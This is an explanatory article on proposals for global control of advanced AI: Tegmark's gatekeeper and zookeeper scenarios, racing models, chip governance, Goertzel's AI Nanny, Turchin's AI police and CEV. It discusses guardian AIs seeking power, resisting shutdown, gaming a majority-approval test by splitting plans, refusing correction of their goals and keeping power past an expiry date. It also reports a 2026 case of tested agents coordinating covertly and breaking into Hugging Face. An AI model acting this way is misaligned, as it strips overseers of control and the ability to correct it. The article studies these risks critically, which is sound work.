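# Proposals for Global Control of Advanced AI: Gatekeeper and Zookeeper Models

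## What the gatekeeper and zookeeper models are

The gatekeeper and zookeeper models describe two ways humanity might survive artificial intelligence far more capable than people. In a gatekeeper model, one authority stops everyone else from building or using dangerous AI and otherwise interferes as little as it can. In a zookeeper model, a superior AI keeps humans alive under its care, but they have no say over their collective future. Both models place a single power above all others, which leaves open who could correct or remove it if it went wrong.

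The names "gatekeeper" and "zookeeper" come from *Life 3.0*, in which the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketched twelve ways the world might look after the present race to build human-level AI. He did not claim that the list was complete, but he wanted it to span the range of hopes and fears he had met among researchers. Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond the human level. As of October 2026, people dispute whether the strongest systems already count as AGI, and none of them is a superintelligence in this sense. The machine guardians therefore remain hypothetical, whereas an authority staffed by humans could start work with existing institutions.

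### The twelve scenarios

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the list in one page for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded. The grouping below follows the one at the end of Tegmark's chapter.

| What becomes of superintelligence and humans | Scenario | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| They coexist | Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth |
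| | Libertarian Utopia | Humans, machines and hybrids of the two live side by side under property rights |
| | Protector God | A hidden AI steers events for human happiness and lets people feel in control |
| | Benevolent Dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| Something prevents superintelligence | Gatekeeper | One superintelligence exists only to stop the creation of another |
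| | 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research |
| | Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological life |
| | Egalitarian Utopia | People abolish property and share a guaranteed income, so they have little incentive to build superintelligence |
| Humans die out | Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans |
| | Descendants | AI replaces humans, who accept it as their worthy offspring |
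| | Self-Destruction | Humans destroy themselves by other means before anyone builds superintelligence |

Self-Destruction fits awkwardly, since no superintelligence ever appears in it. Tegmark puts it with the extinctions, as the case where nothing replaces us.

The Gatekeeper in the table is a machine, an idea Tegmark credits to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. A treaty organisation or a government could also do its job, by blocking dangerous AI and leaving the rest of life alone. The 1984 scenario is the harshest form of human gatekeeping. Writers on AI safety also use "gatekeeper" for the person who guards a single confined AI and must refuse to let it out, as in the Enslaved God scenario. Here the word means whoever, or whatever, controls who may build AI at all.

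Tegmark describes the Zookeeper scenario but does not propose it. His closing summary lists it under "friendly AI" because the superintelligence chooses to keep humans around, but the humans in the scenario lament their fate. The closest actual proposals are for benevolent machine rule, in which an AI makes the major decisions and people live well. Tegmark describes Earth under his Benevolent Dictator as a highly enriched zoo environment that humans greatly enjoy. The AI makes the decisions in both scenarios, but it gives people a better life in the Benevolent Dictator one.

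The strongest versions of both models fit the term "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom allows that such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, so that people would hardly notice it from day to day, which is close to Tegmark's Gatekeeper. A treaty body is not a singleton if its members can defy or leave it, however sweeping its ban.

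### The race that the proposals answer

The argument for a central authority starts from the competition among several companies and states to build the most capable AI. A single careless or hostile developer could harm everyone, including those who took every precaution, and each developer fears that restraint would give a rival the lead.

A game with invented numbers shows the trap. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to wait until they can build safely or to race ahead. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

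| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

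Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for a trap of this kind: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff for defecting whatever the rest do, a better result for all if everyone cooperates, and serious obstacles to enforcement. This is a preliminary working paper by one author, but the conditions come from long-established game theory. Game theory also shows that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing cheats in later rounds, if they are patient, the game has no end, and each can see the others' moves. A race to superintelligence meets these requirements poorly, because the winner might end the game and much of the work is done in secret.

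An outside authority can remove the trap by changing the payoffs. Suppose it catches a racer with probability p and then imposes a loss of F. Against a rival who holds back, racing yields 5 − pF on average and restraint yields 3. Against a rival who races, racing yields 1 − pF and restraint yields 0. Restraint is the better choice in both cases once pF exceeds 2. The less reliable the authority's inspections are, the harsher its penalty must be. With a penalty of 4, it has to catch more than half of all racers; with a penalty of 20, more than one in ten is enough.

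The case for a gatekeeper depends largely on what the developers believe. A values racing alone at 5 only because A expects to control what it builds. If both developers thought disaster likely, and valued any outcome with one racer at −5 and a joint race at −10, each would do best to hold back whatever the other did, and neither would need restraining. A gatekeeper is therefore useful when some developers are optimistic, malicious or indifferent.

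Real developers also choose how much care to take, which a simple yes-or-no game leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model with degrees of caution. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

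In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds a risk of ε. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n), and teams choose full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams, but five teams still face a 60 percent risk.

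Fewer teams and less hostility therefore make this race safer, which supports merging projects or putting them under common rules. (However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins.) But if the two teams in the example learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that finds itself weak, or sees a rival close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. Inspectors who reveal how close the race is but have no power to stop it might therefore do harm. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy also does harm, because it makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

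These conclusions come from a model rather than measurements, and the model's assumption of a single prize for whoever finishes first may be wrong. The pressure to race weakens if AI improves more slowly. Tegmark points out that a rapid takeoff, from below human level to far above it within days, would favour a single winner, while progress over decades would give competitors time to catch up and leave power spread among many.

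Tegmark nevertheless argues that only a global totalitarian state could make broad relinquishment of a transformative technology last. If only some groups give it up, he says, the others gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over. His example is China's defeat by Britain in the First Opium War. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, but the Europeans had developed firearms more aggressively. His conclusion seems stronger than this premise allows. In the payoff table, restraint requires a penalty that is likely enough and large enough, and whether this takes total surveillance depends on how easily a builder can hide.

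### Why chips offer a point of control

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need so much compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) of continuous work. A single chip of the same kind would need more than 2,700 years. Training at that scale within a useful time therefore requires thousands of specialised chips, along with electricity and cooling for them.

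Ideas and software spread easily, but chips are physical goods from a narrow supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. With the cooperation of a few such firms and their governments, an authority could track chips from the factory to the data centre. It would then know who could carry out a very large training run, and it could refuse supplies to those who broke the rules.

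The method has limits. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a legal threshold in FLOP becomes less effective over time. Copying a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so one theft can undo a careful licensing system. Dasdan goes further and counts impossible verification and low barriers to entry among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. That looks overstated for the largest training runs, as long as they need large numbers of scarce chips, but it becomes more convincing as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls.

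### Four questions about any central authority

The power may belong to a machine, a group of states, an international agency or a private company far ahead of its competitors. The formal owner of an AI project may not have actual control over it. For example, a council may own the project while the engineers who run the computers make the important decisions.

The proposals differ in what the controlling power forbids. A narrow gatekeeper might outlaw only superintelligence, or only training runs above a certain number of FLOP. A broader one might also control research, chips or the use of finished systems. Under benevolent machine rule, the ban on rival AI is one of many laws.

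The authority could check compliance in ways ranging from counting chips and inspecting data centres to watching every person on Earth. The authority itself would also have to be checked, because if it secretly built the forbidden system, it would have no competitors.

A global authority's power might lapse on a fixed date, or its members might withdraw, vote it out or cut off its funds. Tegmark compares government to a bargain in which people give it power so that it can punish cheats, and notes that they may overthrow it if it gives them too little in return. A superintelligence that controlled the world's weapons and surveillance would face no such threat. Bostrom says of a bad singleton that "all the eggs are in one basket," though he sees real benefits in a good one.

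## Machines that block rivals, as in Tegmark's Gatekeeper and Goertzel's AI Nanny

Some proposals would use one AI to block other, dangerous AIs. A machine could watch every data centre at once and react faster than any regulator, but people would have to give it power over the whole world and trust it to use that power only as intended. Tegmark's Gatekeeper would do only this job, and would do it forever. The AI Nanny, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), would also fight disease and scarcity, and would give up its power within 200 years.

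### The Gatekeeper and its single goal

In the Gatekeeper's world, as Conn summarizes it, people have plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people have become cyborgs. The Gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible, so people could presumably settle matters such as property, government and religion for themselves. But technological progress is "forever stymied".

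A ban on superintelligence would deprive humans of the inventions that only a superintelligence could make. It would also rule out any research that might lead to superintelligence, such as work on better learning algorithms or implants that raise human intelligence. This boundary is hard to draw. A cyborg who kept adding computing power to their brain would at some point become a superintelligence, and the Gatekeeper would have to stop them before then.

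The Gatekeeper would be a superintelligence, so it could presumably cure diseases that human doctors cannot. But its goal would give it no reason to do so, and each discovery it shared might help someone build a rival.

The instruction to interfere as little as necessary also doesn't specify how reliably the Gatekeeper must block rivals. If the designers accept a 1 percent chance that a rival slips through over 1,000 years, the chance in any one year must stay below about 0.001 percent. But the Gatekeeper has no end date, and at that yearly rate a rival would more likely than not appear within 70,000 years. The total risk would stay small forever only if the yearly risk kept falling, so the Gatekeeper would have to become more intrusive or better at blocking rivals.

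An off switch would weaken the Gatekeeper. Anyone who wanted to build a superintelligence would first try to seize the switch, so the Gatekeeper would be only as reliable as the people guarding the switch. Designers who cared only about blocking rivals would have reason to leave it out, but then people could never correct a mistake in the design.

### Goertzel's temporary guardian

Goertzel worried about the Singularity, futurists' term for the runaway change that might follow once machines far exceed human intelligence. He thought nobody could stop technology from advancing and nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would reliably stay friendly. In his view, a mildly superhuman machine could keep the world under control while people worked out how to build a friendly superintelligence. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

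The machine he describes has general intelligence somewhat above the human level. It has access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical space, and it controls a massive force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. It works from an explicit set of goals and chooses whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them. Its programmers give it these goals in advance:

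- It strongly resists changing its own goals.
- It strongly resists any rapid change in its own intelligence.
- It hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods such as food, water, housing and computers.
- It prevents the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals.
- It strongly resists actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
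- It stays open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel calls this a simplified sketch of a class of systems and says that a real one might differ. The phrase "somewhat above the human level" understates the gap he has in mind, since he suggests that the nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. To explain how it would notice a dangerous project, he compares the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison makes the nanny look competent, but it also suggests that humans could do little if the nanny went wrong.

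Goertzel returned to the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). In it, he discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs give up trying to build a superintelligence. A nanny is one way this could happen. The paper allows for a nanny that delays the Singularity or one that prevents it forever. The second kind would be close to the Gatekeeper.

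### The argument from five premises

The essay of 2011 rests the case for a nanny on these premises:

1. People cannot in practice halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent the dangerous events it makes possible.
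4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a predictably high chance of bringing about a full-scale positive Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long-term restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the last premise normative, because it concerns what is desirable, and the other four empirical. He considers each of the empirical premises likely but not certain, and concludes that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea. He treats whether anyone could succeed as a separate question, though he guessed in 2011 that a serious collective effort might take a couple of decades.

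The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because a nanny could be easier to build than a safe superintelligence and still be too hard. Someone also has to build the nanny before a careless developer builds a dangerous AI, which is presumably easier to build than either a safe nanny or a safe superintelligence. A reader made a similar point in a comment beneath the essay, saying that several human-level AIs might appear at around the same time and that the nanny might not be the most powerful of them.

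The argument also depends on how likely the nanny is to work and what happens if it fails. Let q be the chance of catastrophe without a nanny and r the chance that the nanny works as intended. Suppose for simplicity that a working nanny removes the danger completely and a failed one is itself a catastrophe. Building it then improves the odds of survival only if r is greater than 1 − q. The nanny must be more than 80 percent likely to work if the chance of catastrophe without it is 20 percent, but only more than 10 percent likely if that chance is 90 percent. Goertzel's proposal therefore appeals most to people who are very pessimistic about a world without a nanny, and any treaty that lowered the danger would raise the chance of working that the nanny needed to justify building it.

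The claim that nobody can halt technology is broader than the argument requires, because avoiding a dangerous AI might take limits on only a few kinds of work. Goertzel considered such limits, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls "fine-grained relinquishment", but doubted that slow-moving government agencies could enforce them as destructive tools became cheaper. This worry seems fair for software that anyone can run at home, but less so for the largest training runs.

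The nanny's 200-year term is in some tension with the premise against very long restraints, since it spans eight generations of 25 years each. Goertzel can reasonably answer that 200 years is short compared with forever, but that answer depends on the term actually ending on schedule.

### Who would install the machine

Goertzel partly agrees with the objection that a nanny would require a world government. He thinks either one party would have to install the nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. He finds both conceivable, and he expects cooperation to become much easier once leaders see how dangerous the new technologies are.

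Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) point out in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that these proposals don't explain the dangerous part, which is how the machine would gain its worldwide power. It would do so either by conquest or through a peaceful merging of states and AI systems. They think a world government is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions, though states might give up their sovereignty after a visible disaster, for example if a computer virus with AI abilities devastated infrastructure in many countries. Trying to take power unilaterally could start a war before the machine existed, because a state that learned of a rival's plan to build an AI that would suppress all others might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

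Governments that trusted one another enough to install an AI Nanny over them all could probably also agree to ban dangerous AI and inspect one another's data centres, which would leave them able to change their minds later. The nanny would add something only if human inspectors could not keep up, so the case for governments installing one together depends heavily on Goertzel's forecast that they will not.

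The builders might also add a secret override that made the nanny obey them. Goertzel replies that other people who suspected this might capture and torture the developers for the password, which gives developers a good reason not to include an override. But it seems to give them at least as good a reason to hide one. His stronger suggestion is that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override harder to add. Someone would still have to check that the system being switched on was the one everybody had inspected.

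Goertzel's later work gives more weight to this danger of capture. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, a notice for one of his talks, describes a decentralised route to AGI that would prevent any single company or state from taking control of it. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, introduces him as an advocate of "decentralized acceleration". Neither position is a retraction of the AI Nanny, which he had always presented as something to consider and admitted he disliked. But building AGI faster and under dispersed control is nearly the opposite of putting one machine in charge to delay the Singularity.

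### Goals that nobody can state exactly

Another objection is that programmers cannot specify the nanny's goals precisely, and that a nanny with the wrong goals would block changes. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. His main safeguard is to give the nanny the goal of staying open to the possibility that it has misinterpreted its goals, but he concedes that it might misinterpret that one too. He adds that people should get a feel for how the system behaves before giving it too much power, and that it doesn't have to be perfectly safe, only better than the alternatives.

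Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts from Goertzel's proposal on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called jimrandomh found several loopholes in its majority test. The nanny could control how an action is presented, which greatly affects whether people object to it. It could also divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking steps, or choose actions too complex for people to understand. After some years of good service, a majority might trust the machine and object to nothing.

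The nanny could pass the majority test by dividing an unpopular plan into steps. Suppose it wants to close all independent AI laboratories, and 70 percent of people would oppose this if they heard the whole plan. It first restricts the sale of certain chips, then requires permits for large computers, then lets the permits expire. If each step attracted only 30 percent opposition, the nanny would pass the test three times and still reach a result that most people would have opposed. A stricter test could cover the whole plan, but someone would have to define what counts as one plan, and the nanny would know far more about its plans than the voters did.

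The same commenter thought that letting humans make suggestions to the nanny was a security hole, because a clever person might persuade it to adopt a worse interpretation of its goals. He suggested that it take advice only from a small group of exceptionally good thinkers. This might make manipulation less likely, but it would give enormous influence to whoever chose the group, and its members would have to stay sane and keep their values for up to 200 years.

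Goertzel also imagines a critic who asks what happens if someone notices a fatal flaw just after people switch on the nanny. His whole reply is "Oops." The objection is probably the most serious in the essay, and a trial period does not fully answer it. A machine with limited power may behave well because it has few chances to do harm, so its record under supervision would be weak evidence of how it would behave as ruler of the world.

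### Why an obedient nanny would still need power

Critics told Goertzel that the AI Nanny might drop its goals and become a dictator. He replied that they were treating the machine as if it were human. In his view, "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and a system designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them with selfish ones.

That reasonably answers the fear of a greedy machine, but a machine can seek power without any change of goals, because power is useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems would tend to acquire resources and power. Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI that competes for survival with others of roughly equal strength. A nanny would have no equals, and one of its goals would be to keep it that way for 200 years.

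Goertzel's design requires the AI Nanny to pursue supremacy. The nanny must prevent any technology that threatens its work, and human attempts to remove it could easily count as a threat. Turchin and colleagues expect any first AI with such a task to build up military strength to stop other AIs and to keep people or governments from switching it off. An AI Nanny that followed its instructions could therefore behave much like an AI whose goal was to rule, at least until it had to hand over control.

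### How much of the safety problem remains

According to Turchin and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), that making the AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If so, the nanny would save little time. Goertzel finds it wholly implausible that a nanny could be as hard to build as a self-improving AI that stays friendly. He sees keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself as a deep philosophical and technical problem, and building the nanny as "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

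To see how far each side is right, it helps to divide the work into parts.

| Task | Safe self-improving superintelligence | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| State goals that remain acceptable when a powerful machine carries them out | Needed | Needed |
| Make the machine adopt those goals | Needed | Needed |
| Keep the goals intact while the machine rewrites itself | Needed | Mostly avoided, if the limits on self-modification hold |
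| Keep the meaning of the goals stable as the world changes | Needed | Needed for up to 200 years |
| Gather good evidence of safety before the machine holds power | Needed | Needed, though a less intelligent machine may be easier to test |

Goertzel's design removes one very hard task and might ease another. The commenter jimrandomh, who was otherwise critical, agreed that temporarily capping an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard, but only for a shorter period during development and testing. He argued that a capped AI with full control over the world would present most of the same difficulties as an uncapped one. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection therefore looks largely right for the nanny Goertzel describes. It might not apply to a much weaker machine with much less power, if such a machine could still do the job.

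### Turchin's AI police

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, the futurist Alexey Turchin proposes a worldwide surveillance system run by narrow AI, meaning AI that is strong at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. Its strength would come from large amounts of data and the resources of a state. The system, which he calls "AI police", would identify people and companies engaged in illegal AI research, and every research centre capable of such work would have to install its monitoring instruments. It would also monitor for early signs of danger, as a fire detector does for smoke.

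Turchin describes four steps toward this system. First, a state gains a decisive lead, large enough to impose its will on all rivals, and knows that it has one. It then uses the lead to take over the world. Next, it builds the AI police, which would also watch for biological and nuclear threats. Finally, it bans advanced AI research altogether or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path. He thinks the most likely place for such a project is an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, such as the US National Security Agency or its Chinese counterparts.

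The requirement that the state know about its lead is hard to meet. Turchin's example is the late 1940s, when the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons but the Soviet Union vaguely claimed to know the secret too. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. He therefore thinks the state first needs a lead in information, so that it can see what its rivals have. He also expects any such lead to last no more than a year, which leaves little time to check.

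Turchin says he does not recommend this plan, which he calls dangerous and possibly immoral. He would prefer countries to set up a committee through the United Nations to prevent global risks, although he thinks even this committee would need AI police. Yet he ends by saying that the plan may be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. This tension comes from his assumptions that nobody can build a safe self-improving AI and that the major powers will not agree to stop.

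A narrow system would avoid many of the problems of controlling a superior mind, but it might not be accurate enough. Suppose a million people have the skills to build a forbidden AI and 100 of them try. A system that catches 99 percent of these builders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would identify 99 builders and about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a hundred would be guilty. Human investigators would have to find out which ones were, or the police would have to punish people on very weak evidence.

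The people in charge would also hold the power that Goertzel gave to his machine, and Turchin warns that they might form a totalitarian or thoroughly corrupt government. He notes that an overcentralized system often has a blind spot at its centre, so AI police could watch every laboratory except their operators' own. He suggests that universal transparency or a network without a centre might avoid this, but he does not explain how.

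Turchin and colleagues rank four kinds of AI nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The second is a large AI built by an international project, with knowledge drawn from stored solutions and data about the world. AI police are third, and Goertzel's superhuman nanny is at the top. Turchin and colleagues suggest that building the second kind from opaque neural networks would keep it from improving itself, and that its enormous size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. But opacity would also make the system harder for humans to check, and an AI probably doesn't need to understand its own workings to train a better one.

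### What the Hugging Face incident suggests

Goertzel's confidence that a nanny would keep its goals depended on those goals being explicitly written, as he expected them to be in the first advanced AI systems. He allowed that turning an AI into a nanny might be harder if its designers only weakly understood how it worked inside. The leading systems of 2026 are much closer to that harder case. They are neural networks that acquire much of their behaviour in training, and developers can give them written instructions but cannot read a complete list of their goals from the network.

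In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that many of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

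The incident is evidence against the assumption that an AI with an assigned task will stay within the limits its developers intended. It does not contradict Goertzel's point about anthropomorphism, because in METR's interpretation the agents had not acquired a human lust for power. A guardian could also exceed its mandate, for example by treating ordinary computer science as a threat because this made its main task easier. The agents' cooperation suggests a further risk for designs that divide the guardian into many separate AIs, since the division protects people only if those AIs do not work together against them.

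The evidence has limits. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they had more reason than most AI systems to look for ways into computers. Nobody had designed them to guard anything, and a single incident cannot show how often a purpose-built guardian would fail. But proponents of such a guardian need strong positive evidence that it would keep its mandate, because they could not easily repair a failure. As of October 2026 they do not have that evidence, and the incident shows that keeping AI agents within set limits is difficult even when the developer still controls the computers they run on.

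### An expiry date without an enforcer

The Gatekeeper never gives up its power, so people considering building one at least know that the decision is final. The AI Nanny has an expiry date, but no human could enforce it, because by year 200 the nanny would have controlled the world's surveillance systems and robots for generations. If it failed to step down, people's only recourse would be its own goal of listening to them.

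A commenter on Althaus's post, Richard Kennaway, compared the nanny to Britain's income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. The nanny would be harder to end than the tax, because Parliament could refuse to renew the tax, and voters could elect a Parliament that would, whereas the nanny itself would decide whether to give up power.

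The handover also conflicts with the rest of the nanny's instructions. The nanny must give control to a more intelligent AI, yet it must prevent technologies that threaten its goals, and a more intelligent AI is an obvious example. Someone would have to design and test the successor while the nanny was still in charge. Carl Shulman, who helped develop the racing model discussed earlier, suggested in the same thread that Goertzel probably meant the nanny to stop only unauthorized or unsupervised work. That removes the outright contradiction, but the nanny would still have to decide whether its more intelligent successor was safe, a problem that humans could not solve when they built the nanny.

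Goertzel does not claim to know what would happen after 200 years. If the hard problems were still unsolved, he says, people could relaunch the nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for handing over control. If they solved the problems after only 20 years, they would have to wait for the other 180, and he recommends patience. A fixed date is a poor fit for a task that might take 20 years or 500. A condition such as "when a safe successor exists" would fit better, but the nanny would have to decide when the condition was met, and it could keep deciding that it was not.

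## Machines that look after humanity, from the Benevolent Dictator to the Zookeeper

An AI that only blocked rivals would leave people with disease, poverty and war. An AI that looked after people might end all of these, but it would have to take over decisions that people now make for themselves. Among Tegmark's scenarios, the Protector God leaves people the most choice, the Benevolent Dictator less, and the Zookeeper hardly any.

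### Three kinds of keeper

The Protector God tries to make people happy, and it treats their sense of being in charge as part of that happiness. In Conn's summary, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists. People run their own governments and make their own discoveries, though some discoveries follow hints from the AI that people never notice. The AI announces no bans, but attempts to build a rival superintelligence would presumably keep failing for what looked like ordinary reasons.

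People don't know that the AI rules them, so they cannot complain about it. Those who suspect the truth could ask why the AI allows so much suffering, as believers have long asked about God. Tegmark answers that the AI would reveal itself if it helped too often. He compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who could not act on every German message they read without showing that they had broken the code. The AI also has to hold back technology that people could not plausibly have invented, so a child might die of a disease that the AI knows how to cure.

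The Benevolent Dictator rules openly. Its programmers told it to study human behaviour, brains and genes to work out what human flourishing is, and then to bring it about. It concludes that people want different kinds of life, so it divides Earth into sectors that mostly have their own rules. One sector strictly enforces the rules of a religion, for example, while others are for learning, pleasure or wildlife. Someone might study physics in one sector all week and spend the weekend in another. In every sector, the AI forbids people to harm others, make weapons, evade its surveillance or try to create a rival superintelligence.

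This AI has abolished disease, poverty and crime, but many people are still dissatisfied. Some want more children than it allows, some resent the surveillance or the ban on weapons, and some find their lives hollow. People can choose between sets of local rules, but they cannot change the rules that apply everywhere or decide humanity's overall direction.

The Zookeeper keeps humans for its own purposes, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Doing so takes almost none of its resources. It gives people food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch. They may do whatever their enclosure permits, but presumably they may not leave or interfere with the Zookeeper's other projects. Tegmark notes that people design zoos more for the visitors' happiness than for the pandas', so he expects these humans to live less fulfilling lives than they could.

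The Protector God scenario gives people the most everyday choice but also involves the most deception, since they may spend their lives debating policies that make no difference. Under the Benevolent Dictator, people at least know who made the rules and can argue about them.

### How good care could turn into a zoo

A friendly AI could also end up keeping humans in a zoo. In one scenario Tegmark describes, the designers tell such an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. The AI confines them to a huge complex, where it feeds them and entertains them with virtual reality and drugs, and it uses the rest of Earth for other things. The AI has followed its instructions, but the designers left too much out of them.

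An AI can promote welfare only as it measures it. Suppose it scores each life by comfort, which it estimates from health records and brain activity. An independent life scores 8 for comfort and would score another 5 for things the AI does not measure, such as achievement and self-respect. A fully managed life scores 9 for comfort but would score only 1 for those other things. The independent life is better, by 13 to 10, but the AI compares only the comfort scores and puts everyone under full management.

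If people could leave, their departure would be evidence that the score was missing something. But the AI rates life outside at only 8, so it has a reason to stop them from leaving for their own good, which would remove that evidence. Complaints don't help much either, because the AI can count a complaint as a kind of discomfort and treat it with a drug.

People might ask the AI to add self-respect to its definition of welfare. The AI would judge this request by its current definition. The change would send people back to independent lives and lower their score from 9 to 8, so the AI would refuse. Only someone with power over the AI could then correct the mistake.

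Even an accurate definition might go out of date. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that care helps to form people's values, which are not fixed objects that engineers can find and encode. It holds that good care produces people who can care for things themselves and engage meaningfully in life. The paper takes up the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that relying on machines could enfeeble humans. The writer Brian Christian sees such enfeeblement as a possible effect of distorted care, which spoils people and makes them passive. A useful test of any keeper would therefore be whether people become more or less capable under it.

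In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) warned of a similar outcome. He cited the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and distress but care nothing for their liberty. He argued that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so an AI with a list of ten moral principles would ignore everything not on the list. But he did not think a zoo was the most likely result of careless design, because most people who made such mistakes would also get the engineering wrong, and their AI would kill everyone.

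### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had matured further together. It would act on the wishes these improved versions of people shared, rather than on a list of values written by its designers. He called these shared wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

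His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B. In harder cases the AI would have to predict how Fred's opinions would change after years of learning and argument. Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.
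- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear these wishes are, not just how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a particular future. Where people's wishes did not converge, it would leave the options open. If the wishes were too chaotic overall, it would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

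The programmers would write this procedure, but their wishes would count no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky imagined advising al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include everyone in the extrapolation. He thought they would give him the same advice, so he should follow it. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were against CEV, the AI would turn into something else or shut down. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to replace CEV once people were wise enough.

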